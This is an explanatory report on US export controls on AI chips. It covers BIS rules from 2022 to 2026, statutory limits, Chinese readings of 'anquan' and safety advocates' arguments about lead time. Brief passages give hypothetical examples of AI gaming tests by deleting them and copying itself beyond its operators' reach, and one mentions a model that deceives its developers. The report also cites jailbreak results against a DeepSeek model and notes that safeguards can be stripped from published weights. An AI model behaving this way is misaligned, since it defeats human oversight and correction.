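# US chip export controls: the official reasons, the AI safety reasons, and Chinese readings of the difference

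## Export controls, AI safety and the terms of the dispute

US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips require sellers to get government permission before sending the most advanced processors to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has issued and revised these rules since October 2022. In the first of them, BIS (2022) said that China was using such chips to modernise its armed forces, design weapons of mass destruction and monitor its own citizens.

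Many safety advocates (researchers, organisations and company leaders who argue publicly for reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI) support the same controls for other reasons. They hope the controls will allow more time for research on making AI systems reliable, limit the number of frontier developers, or make a later international agreement enforceable. Chinese officials and scholars often reply that talk of safety or security is a cover for containment, meaning an effort to hold back China's overall development and not only its military programmes.

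None of the reasons that BIS gave in 2022 for the export controls concerns an AI system escaping human control, which is among the things safety advocates fear most. A government targeted by the controls can take that gap as a sign that somebody is hiding the real motive. But people often support the same law for different reasons, and the difference alone doesn't make anyone dishonest. Whether the government's inference is fair depends partly on how BIS makes its rules, what the law permits it to aim at, and what each party means by "safety".

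### How a chip control works

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs "dual-use" goods. *Export Control Reform* (2019), the chapter of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, defines these as items with both civilian applications and military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law-enforcement-related applications. AI chips easily fit this definition. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), BIS handles commercial goods that could become part of a weapon, while the State Department licenses exports of actual weapons and the Treasury runs financial sanctions.

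The core of the agency's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, is the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number. In October 2022 BIS added one entry for high-performance chips (3A090) and another for computers that contain them (4A090). Exporters can still send a listed item to the destinations named in its entry if they get a licence. Each entry also gives a formal "reason for control". For these chips BIS chose "regional stability", a category too broad to show much about its motive.

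The requirement also applies to chips made outside the United States, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Under what BIS calls a foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. A Taiwanese factory that uses American design software or machinery can therefore need a US licence to supply a Chinese customer.

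The licence review policy determines how officials treat an application. For most of the chips and equipment in the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them grounds to approve it. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without a default answer. BIS can switch between these policies without changing the control list, and so can turn a near-embargo into supervised trade. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing. Exporters of the H200 still needed a licence, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies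 are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

The legal meaning of "export" also limits the controls. Shipping a chip to Shanghai is an export, but for years renting out the same chip from a data centre in a third country was not. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this exemption to a 2009 advisory opinion that BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed the exemption. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of chip speed, or roughly 570 chips at the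 21,000-unit ceiling that BIS set for case-by-case review in January.

### Where the agency states its reasons

Every rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, opens with a preamble. *Preamble requirements*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, obliges the agency to explain the rule's basis and purpose to a reader "who is not an expert in the subject area." The preamble must begin with a summary of the action, why it is needed and its intended effect. The preamble gives the agency's reasons but has no legal force of its own, so exporters are bound only by the amendments printed after it. Miriam Vincent of the US National Archives wrote in an email, *The role of a preamble in an IBR* (2013), that the preamble is a required section but contains no regulatory text.

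In ordinary US rulemaking, readers can give such a statement quite a lot of weight, because the agency's reasons have met some opposition by the time it issues a final rule. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes the normal sequence, in which an agency publishes a proposal, collects public comments, and then issues a final rule whose preamble responds to the major criticisms and explains why the agency did not choose the alternatives.

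The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued most of the chip rules as interim final rules, which take effect at once and are open to public comment afterwards. The first parts of the 2022 rule took effect on 7 October, and BIS accepted comments until 12 December. It used the same form for *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), for *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and again in November 2026. The Export Control Reform Act allows this because it exempts export controls from the usual duty to give notice and hear comments. The Act also has a separate procedure for emerging technologies that includes a comment period, but in 2022 BIS declined to use it for chipmaking equipment, citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions.

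The U.S. Code also exempts functions under this part of the Act from the general provisions on judicial review of agency action, and Cremean concludes that courts will uphold export-related agency decisions. Congress kept one check for itself by requiring the President to notify two committees in advance of any proposed amendment to the regulations and explain its "intent and rationale". The preamble to a chip rule is therefore good evidence of the reasons the government was willing to put on record. It is weaker evidence that the government gave all its reasons, since nobody outside government had the chance to press for the others before the rule took effect.

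Nor is the agency always the author. In a press release about the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term the release uses where most people would write AI.)

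Outside observers often describe the purpose of the controls more broadly than the 2022 preamble does. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), presents them as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to obtain the computing power for frontier AI models "for military and civilian purposes". BIS wrote in 2022 of limiting AI and supercomputing "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The law firm may well be right about the effect of the controls, and perhaps about the intention, but its description is commentary, and the official reasons are those BIS gives in its rules and guidance.

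### What the statute allows

Congress set out the purposes of export controls in section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which begins by limiting their use. The United States is to use controls only after fully considering the effect on its own economy, and only to the extent necessary for two purposes. The first is to restrict items that would harm US national security by making a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. The second is to significantly further US foreign policy or to fulfil declared international obligations.

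Several of the more specific purposes concern weapons and violence: the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and of conventional arms, terrorism, foreign military programmes that could threaten the United States or its allies, and deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. Others are to preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States and to strengthen its defence industry. Human rights and the promotion of democracy are included as part of foreign policy, which gave BIS a statutory basis for its concern about surveillance.

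The Act devotes a paragraph to technological leadership. It states that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, and that this leadership depends on American companies being competitive in global markets. It instructs the government to evaluate controls continually so that they do not damage that leadership. Leadership is here a reason for caution about controls at least as much as a reason to impose them. The next section, on the President's authority, is less cautious. It directs the President to maintain US leadership in science and technology and to protect American technological advances by prohibiting unauthorised transfers to foreigners, particularly where a country may pose a significant threat.

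The statement does not list slowing another country's civilian economy as a purpose. But "military potential" is an imprecise term. A country's general strength in computing contributes to what its armed forces could do in ten years, so an official who reads the term broadly can use it to justify a wide range of measures. Cremean writes that policymakers deliberately drafted the Act broadly, with emerging technologies and China in mind, so that agencies could interpret it expansively. However, the government may use its authority under the Act only to further the objectives in the statement, which do not mention AI or accidents with a technology that nobody intended as a weapon.

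### Chips and the risks of advanced AI

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model's output improves, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, spread the work over many thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. They need more chips afterwards to run the finished model for its users. This processing power is usually called compute. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law notice on BIS's January 2025 rule, describes large clusters of advanced chips as "necessary to train" the most advanced models.

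Chips are also easier for customs officers to control than the other inputs to AI. They are physical objects that have to be manufactured and shipped, whereas software crosses a border in seconds and developers publish much of it openly. US controls on AI have accordingly concentrated on hardware, as Cremean observes, with only narrow controls on software. BIS created a control list entry for the weights of certain models in January 2025, but announced that May that it would not enforce the rule containing the entry. It formally removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

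Nobody can sort chips by purpose at the border, because the processor that trains a translation program can also help to model a nuclear explosion. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2022 that China's "military-civil fusion" policy, which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses. A control on such a general-purpose input slows all of its uses. People with different worries can therefore support the same rule, and readers cannot tell from its text which worry prevailed.

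Safety advocates have their own concerns about alignment, loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a programming assistant trained to make faulty software pass its tests might learn to delete the tests instead of fixing the software. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an advanced system, for instance because it has copied itself to computers its operators cannot reach. Catastrophic misuse can happen even when the system does not malfunction. A person with little training in biology could ask a capable model how to make and spread a dangerous virus and get a competent answer.

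Catastrophic misuse fits the statute's language about weapons proliferation fairly well, although Congress had in mind goods that cross borders, not advice from a chatbot. Alignment and loss of control fit less well. The 2022 preamble describes the danger of a government deliberately using technology that works, whereas an alignment failure can happen to any developer, in California as easily as in Beijing.

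### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually use "safety" for protection from accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection from enemies. Chinese uses one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both. Food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. The Chinese term for AI safety, *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), can equally well mean AI security, so a translator has to choose one or print both. When major Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, the English version used "AI safety and security".

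A Chinese technical standard shows how much the two senses overlap. Writing in 2025 for the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and official language, Alex Colville examined standards released that March by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. They require developers to guard against 31 "main safety and security risks" (主要安全风险) and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. Some of the risks match international practice, but violations of "core socialist values" top the list, including undermining national unity and endangering national security. Sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped write treat the democratisation of Taiwan as a threat to national unity, so a chatbot that discusses it freely would, on this reading, be unsafe.

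Colville takes this as a warning to Western observers who see Chinese and foreign views of AI safety converging. Ten of the 17 companies behind the December pledge contributed to the standards, so Colville thinks the pledge probably carries the same political meaning. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, reads the term's vagueness differently. He argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to include international concerns under it, including existential risks from AI. The two readings are compatible. The standards show what a company must test before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and a regulator of public chatbots would naturally care most about what the chatbots say. The standards are poor evidence of what a Chinese scientist means by *anquan* at a conference on loss of control.

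The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", which complicates the dispute over chips. When an American insists that a control serves AI safety, and not merely national security, a Chinese translator has to add words to convey the distinction. The same word appears in a term used by Chinese critics of US policy, *fan anquan hua* (泛安全化), or "pan-securitisation", which means treating ordinary economic or technical matters as national security threats.

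## The reasons the US government gave, 2022 to 2025

Critics who complain of pan-securitisation believe that Washington has stretched the word "security" until it covers ordinary trade. The natural place to check this is the preambles in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its rules. BIS's account of the danger began in October 2022 with what the Chinese state was doing with supercomputers, and by January 2025 it also included what a terrorist group might do with a stolen AI model.

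### October 2022: the uses BIS named

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the first rule followed extensive study of how advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment contribute to "military modernization", including weapons of mass destruction, and to human rights abuses. It said China was using advanced computing to make its military planning, logistics and decisions faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals interception. According to BIS, China was also running calculations for nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other advanced missiles, analysing the effects of weapons on a battlefield, and using AI surveillance tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

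BIS offered some evidence for its nuclear and supercomputing claims. The new rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the agency's Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities, another five in 2019 for work on very fast computers with military ties, and seven more in 2021 for supporting the Chinese armed forces or weapons programmes. It also quoted a 2021 forecast by the US intelligence agencies that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. Its claims about AI in military planning and surveillance are plausible, but BIS cited no comparable evidence in the part of the preamble that introduced them.

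BIS said it aimed to limit China's AI and supercomputing for uses contrary to US interests, and it used nearly the same words about China's capacity to make chips. But in one sentence it left out the qualifier about uses, writing that "the ability to produce indigenously within China" advanced chips of these types would be contrary to US national security and foreign policy interests. Taken alone, that is an objection to a Chinese industry whatever its products are for. The sentence comes straight after the forecast about nuclear missiles and a remark that such chips can go into them, so BIS may have been thinking only of military production. Still, a Chinese official looking for evidence of containment would not have to distort the sentence much. The official could also point out that BIS mentioned China's announced intent "to become the world leader in AI by 2030" before it named any military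 use.

Under the older rules, Americans generally needed a licence to assist a foreign weapons programme only if they knew they were doing so. BIS argued that China's military-civil fusion policy had made this hard to know. It therefore required Americans to get a licence to support the production of the most advanced chips in China, even when they cannot determine what the chips are for. For example, an American engineer who services machines at a Chinese plant making advanced memory chips would need a licence even if all the chips she had seen leave the plant were used in phones.

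The rules depended on a factory's owner as well as its location. BIS made an exception to its presumption of denial and promised case-by-case review for chipmaking items going to factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. A civilian chip from a foreign-owned plant in China is just as useful to a Chinese weapons designer as one from a Chinese-owned plant, so the exception makes more sense if BIS was worried about who controls the output and the know-how. It also spared allied companies a large loss. BIS itself said officials would weigh technology level, customers and compliance plans.

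### October 2023: AI models become part of the explanation

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published two rules on the same day, one on chips and supercomputers and the other on chipmaking equipment. BIS summarised their purpose as "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". In the introduction to the chip rule, it again listed weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and "high-tech surveillance applications".

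The main addition concerned AI models. In 2022 BIS had treated AI as one of several uses for a fast computer. In 2023 it wrote that developers use advanced chips to train advanced AI models, which can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. BIS wrote that China wanted the chips for such models because it had a "goal of surpassing the military capabilities" of America and its allies.

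That phrase sets a broader standard than the 2022 list did. The list named specific uses, such as nuclear simulation, and an inspector could in principle find out whether a given computer runs one. Surpassing another country's military capabilities depends on relative strength, and almost any advance in computing adds a little to that. The Export Control Reform Act names preserving US "qualitative military superiority" as a purpose, so BIS had legal grounds for the comparison. But the comparison also makes China's general technical progress a military matter, which brings the official reason closer to what Chinese critics mean by containment.

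In the same introduction, BIS gave American technological leadership as a reason to keep the controls narrow, not as a reason to hold China back. It wrote that in 2022 it had focused on key technologies so as "not to undercut U.S. technology leadership or unduly interfere with commercial trade", and then cited the statute's statement that national security depends on such leadership.

The 2022 rule took effect before the public could comment, so the 2023 preamble also contains BIS's first replies to comments on that rule. The agency had received 43 relevant comments on 78 topics. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was overly broad and that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS answered that it intended the controls "to be as focused as possible" while achieving US national security and foreign policy objectives.

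Several commenters thought BIS should have consulted industry first. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, through which it hears from companies, but that the security concerns required quick action. It said a six-month delay would have allowed end users in China to acquire equipment for making advanced chips and to stockpile parts for future supercomputers. That remark covered buyers in China generally, not just the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers.

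One commenter asked BIS to publish its policy justifications for the existing controls on electronics and computers, or at least to show them to the advisory committees. The commenter said that companies invited to advise on new controls would give better advice if they knew the specific reason for each control. BIS called the request "somewhat outside the scope" of the 2022 rule but agreed to address it. The exchange suggests that even specialists in export law didn't think the preambles gave the full reasoning behind particular thresholds.

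The 2023 rule also extended the chip licence requirement beyond China to other countries of concern, and to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a country under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies operate. But China is the only country whose intentions BIS described in the rule's introduction.

### 2024: memory chips and approved data centres

In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo. This memory consists of stacked memory chips placed close to the processor. A fast AI processor sits idle much of the time if data reach it too slowly, so a country without good memory gets less out of the processors it has. BIS also controlled more of the machines that etch, deposit and print the layers of a chip, along with software that improves those machines or helps engineers design advanced chips.

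A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarised its reasons in a short history of the earlier rules, included in its next major rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS described high-bandwidth memory as "critical to AI training and inference at scale". (Inference is the running of a finished model.) It wrote that the December controls covered chips that "could enable AI applications of national security concern" and the equipment needed to make them. BIS did not say again there which applications it meant, because by this time it treated usefulness for large-scale AI as enough to explain why an item needed controlling.

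BIS had taken a more favourable view of AI in October 2024, when it created a scheme that let approved foreign data centres import chips under security conditions without applying for a licence each time. It justified the scheme by citing AI's potential in health care, education, food supply and climate change. BIS evidently did not regard the spread of advanced computing as harmful in itself. But the scheme excluded data centres in China and other arms-embargoed countries, so BIS was offering those benefits only to recipients it trusted.

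### January 2025: from a hostile state to anyone with the weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Framework on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Citing the Director of National Intelligence, the bureau named four dangers: AI models could serve advanced military and intelligence purposes, make it easier for "non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction", support powerful cyberattacks, and assist human rights violations such as mass surveillance. The military and human rights concerns were familiar from 2022, but the concern about non-experts and the emphasis on cyberattacks were new.

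BIS gave the example of a developer who trains a model on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. A non-expert could then ask the model for laboratory protocols, and for help whenever a step failed, and so produce a weapon cheaply. BIS added that the Department of Homeland Security had reached a similar conclusion in April 2024 about both governments and non-state groups.

BIS argued that a person who holds a model's weights can more easily remove the safeguards that developers build in to stop a chatbot helping with a nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapon. It also argued that weights are data, which anyone can copy and send abroad in moments, so a theft may be impossible to reverse. BIS wrote that a terrorist organisation that obtained the weights of an advanced model could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities of that model." It therefore required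 a licence for the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, with a presumption of denial for recipients outside a group of trusted countries.

Such a model could be stolen, or it could be trained on a large cluster of advanced chips. BIS said its earlier chip controls rested on the judgement that even small numbers of chips were dangerous in the hands of certain military and intelligence services. The new rule, it explained, covered large numbers of chips anywhere, because a large enough cluster could produce an advanced model that somebody might then misuse or divert. BIS therefore required a licence for advanced chips going to any destination, with exceptions for shipments it considered low-risk.

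BIS used the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training to decide whether it was dangerous enough to control, and set the limit at 10²⁶. It called this count "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, though the count does not measure whether the model does what its developer intends. According to a technical note to the rule, a simple network with N weights needs about 2N operations per piece of training data to produce an output and 4N more to work out the corrections. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion pieces of training data would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶, just over the limit.

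BIS did not control published models. In the preamble, it judged that the benefits of making weights openly available outweighed the risks "for now", partly because publication lets small independent groups study the safety and trustworthiness of models and lets governments assess their dangers. It also exempted any unpublished model less capable than the best published one, since nobody would need to steal it. Exporters could consult technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy on where that threshold lay.

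BIS also returned to the argument about American leadership, in stronger words than in 2023. It wrote that national security requires the United States to "maintain technological leadership in the global AI industry", a sentence that Chinese critics could quote with some effect. BIS concluded that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad and store their models there to serve foreign customers, so it was again using the leadership argument to support permitting exports. But it also treated the commercial position of American AI companies as part of national security, unlike in the 2022 list of military and police uses.

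### How close the January 2025 rule came to a safety argument

The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Framework does not mention alignment, loss of control, accidents, or AI systems that pursue goals their operators never gave them. It refers twice to AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and both times a person is in charge. One passage describes agents that help laypeople write code or use scientific tools, and the other describes malicious actors developing agents to conduct cyberattacks.

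Unintended harm comes up once, in a passage BIS quoted from President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum. After listing harms that could result from misuse of AI, including human rights abuses and damage to democratic institutions, the memorandum added that such outcomes "could occur even without malicious intent if AI systems and processes lack sufficient protections." This description would cover a faulty system that leads the police to arrest the wrong people and, with some stretching, a system that its operators can no longer stop. But BIS placed the quotation in its general background on risks and benefits and did not return to it. It justified the individual controls by citing theft, diversion and deliberate misuse.

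In a more important passage, on the policy's benefits, BIS claimed that a gradual spread of advanced AI would allow a fuller understanding of the risks of each generation of models, and "the development of safety mitigations before the most advanced model weights" and the largest clusters spread around the world. The argument is that if other countries receive the most powerful systems later, researchers have a chance to find and deal with the dangers first. BIS did not specify which dangers, and its wording would cover a model that deceives its developers as well as one that explains how to make nerve gas. BIS more likely meant the second kind of danger, since the rest of the preamble is about weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance.

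Near the end of its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote of managing the "risks to national security and public safety posed by technological development at the frontier". BIS attributed the risk here to technology and did not mention a hostile government, so a safety advocate could have written the sentence. Yet BIS proposed making these models available abroad "in a structured, staged manner", which would do nothing about a dangerous model in an American laboratory. The rule did not limit how quickly American companies could train new models at home.

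The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had chosen its limits on chip installations outside the trusted countries to keep approved companies about 12 months, "or one generation", behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. In any one of these countries, an approved company could install chips with a combined total of up to 633 million units of total processing performance at the start of 2025, rising eightfold to about 5.06 billion in 2027. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a web page for exporters, BIS gave the purpose as reducing the risks of "unchecked proliferation". The word "proliferation" comes from arms control, where it refers to the spread of weapons to more countries or groups.

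On that web page, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also listed public statements relating to the rule. One was a speech by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced AI. Commerce Department officials evidently saw some connection between the rule and that work. In its press release, however, BIS described the threat in terms of chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and human rights abuses.

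The conditions for approved data centres were mostly about theft and unwanted customers. Operators had to vet their staff, keep servers in windowless rooms, and have either a roving guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. They had to store controlled model weights on dedicated machines and cap the rate at which data could leave, so that nobody could smuggle out a model bit by bit. They also had to ensure that the chips did not support censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic collection. These are sensible precautions against spies and repressive governments, but few of them would guard against a system that misbehaves while its lawful owner controls it.

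### China in the 2025 framework

The safety language in the 2025 preamble applied least to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen trusted partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could obtain most chips without a licence if the buyers certified that they would follow certain rules. Most other countries received the limited allocations. For China and the other arms-embargoed countries, BIS wrote that it was making "no changes to the strict rules" already in force, which meant a presumption of denial for licence applications.

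India or Brazil could therefore expect to reach a given level of computing about a year after the frontier, by which time somebody might have found and fixed the worst problems. China had no such date. If BIS had restricted China mainly to gain time for safety mitigations, one would expect the restrictions to ease once the mitigations existed. A safety advocate might reply that an indefinite ban would still make sense because Washington could not check whether Chinese developers had adopted any mitigations. BIS did not make that argument, and its stated reasons for the controls on China were still the military and surveillance uses it had named in 2022.

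BIS later restated those reasons slightly differently. In 2022 it wrote broadly of limiting the abilities of "the PRC", the whole People's Republic of China. In January 2025 it described the 2022 controls as an attempt to stop "certain foreign military and intelligence services" from developing advanced weapons modelling and AI. The later wording fits the official reasons better because it separates the Chinese military from Chinese industry. The rule in force did not separate them, and a Chinese maker of translation software still faced the same presumption of denial.

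### May 2025: the withdrawal

Exporters never had to comply with most of the new framework. BIS had given them until 15 May 2025 to prepare, but on 13 May, under the Trump administration, it announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the requirements, promised a formal notice in the Federal Register, and said a replacement would follow. The official record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) lists 67 public comments and a regulatory agenda entry titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

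AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, soon classed the rule as "now defunct" in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS's announcement ended the plan for a gradual worldwide release, and with it the one policy that BIS had linked to safety mitigations. The announcement left in place the older chip controls on China, which BIS had justified by citing military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance.

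BIS announced the withdrawal of the January rule in May 2025, but it did not publish a Federal Register text of equal standing that revisited the dangers described in January. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that officials had stopped believing in those dangers. A government can accept that AI may help terrorists make weapons and still think a worldwide licensing system is the wrong response.

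| Rule | Threat that BIS named | Actor that BIS named | Risk from the AI system itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Military planning and electronic warfare, nuclear and missile design, surveillance | China | None |
| October 2023 | The same weapons and surveillance, with AI models helping to design and use them | China | None in the introduction |
| December 2024 | AI applications "of national security concern" | "Destinations and end users of concern" | None in BIS's later summary |
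| January 2025 | Military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction made by non-experts, cyberattacks, mass surveillance | Countries of concern, terrorists and other malicious actors | One quoted clause on harm "without malicious intent", and one reference to time for unspecified "safety mitigations" |

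## The safety advocates' case for chip controls

BIS mentioned gaining time for "safety mitigations" once, in January 2025, and did not apply that reasoning to China. For many safety advocates, gaining time is the main reason to restrict chips. They also hope the controls will reduce the number of developers racing at the frontier, slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, make a later agreement easier to verify, and keep the most powerful systems away from authoritarian governments. Advocates tend to mix these arguments, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has used most of them. But the arguments rest on different assumptions, and a government that accepted only one would lift the controls at a different point from a government that accepted another.

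### More time for safety work

Amodei explained the lead-time argument in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, reminded him that people concerned with AI safety, including Amodei, had warned for years against an AI race. Amodei replied that if the United States and China are level, it makes sense for both to keep pushing forward, and opponents of American safety laws will argue, correctly in his view, that the laws would let China jump ahead. But if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be ahead.

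A country can widen its lead by building faster or by holding its rival back. Amodei expected the United States to need some acceleration, but acceleration uses up the time that developers need for caution. Export controls widen the lead without using up that time. He said the plan "may be futile".

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the argument needs. Suppose an American developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival. It stops adding capabilities for six months to work on safety while the rival carries on, and it restarts with a lead of six months. Now suppose that export controls slow the rival enough to raise the original lead to 18 months. The developer can take the same six months for safety and still be 12 months ahead, or it can take a full year and keep the six-month lead it would have had anyway. In symbols:

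remaining lead = L + c − s

Here L is the lead without controls, c is the number of months the controls add, and s is the number of months the developer spends on safety.

The American lead gives developers time for safety work only if it is real. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it over by stealing model weights, copying research secrets or distilling American models (training a cheaper model on a better one's answers). A spy who copies the model during six months of safety work wipes out most of an 18-month lead, and export controls on chips can't prevent that.

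The lead may also be small. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on two possible futures for US-Chinese competition, put the best American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. If a developer is four months ahead and pauses for six months to work on safety, it will resume two months behind unless the controls lengthen its lead.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, a company that paused for six months would need a little under seven months to catch up. A developer with a large advantage in chips can therefore pause for longer than its lead and still recover, and the controls help preserve that advantage.

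Scott Alexander made a similar calculation in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in 2025. He estimated that a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years, and that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, reducing a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. He compared this with a projection by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large exports of good chips. On these figures, politicians who oppose safety laws for fear of China should worry much more about chip sales. Alexander's estimate of one to two years seems high compared with the lead of several months that Anthropic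 reported in 2026, though Anthropic blamed the difference on smuggling, rented foreign data centres and distillation.

The lead-time argument also assumes that developers will use the lead for safety work, which the chip rules don't require. An American company that is 18 months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, so it can't pause for safety work without letting that rival catch up. If American companies keep racing one another, the controls produce a longer lead over China but no more safety work.

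The remaining assumption is that the rival doesn't speed up in response. If the controls add six months but provoke a Chinese effort that recovers eight, the original 12-month lead shrinks to 10 months before any of it is used for safety work. Alexander thinks this unlikely because China has long wanted to make its own chips and would do so whether or not it could buy American ones. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund years before the controls. Those dates are good evidence that the controls did not start the Chinese effort, but weaker evidence that they did not enlarge it.

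Amodei accepted part of this objection. When ChinaTalk asked him about Nvidia's argument that American restrictions create customers for its Chinese competitor Huawei, he said China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. He considered that "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. The lead-time argument therefore also depends on a forecast of when the most dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects them around 2040 has reason to fear that the United States is using up its advantage too early.

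### Fewer developers at the frontier

A developer that cannot buy enough chips drops out of the race to build the most capable models, leaving the others with one fewer competitor. Anthropic argued in its 2028 paper that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. In the paper's favourable scenario, the few companies leading at the frontier are all American.

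The number of developers matters because any one of them could make the serious mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each developer has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 11.4 per cent with six developers and 9.6 per cent with five, so removing one reduces the risk only a little. In February 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, so the controls would have left most of these developers in place.

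Amodei cared more about which country the leading AI companies were in than about how many there were. He told ChinaTalk that Western companies "can all be brought under the same law", so that each can adopt an expensive precaution knowing that its competitors must do the same. He saw a "Hobbesian international anarchy" between the United States and China, with no authority over both. If the controls leave only American companies at the frontier, Congress can regulate all of them, though the safety benefit depends on Congress doing so.

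The argument also assumes that the companies left in the race are the careful ones. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, cited a count in which only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The count is fair evidence of weaker public reporting, but it is less informative about what the companies test privately.

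### Slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities

The advocates most worried about catastrophic misuse give the reason closest to the one BIS gave in January 2025. Anthropic observed that Chinese companies often publish the weights of models with dangerous uses, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. It cited a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, against 8 per cent for American models. Chip controls should weaken or delay the openly published Chinese models.

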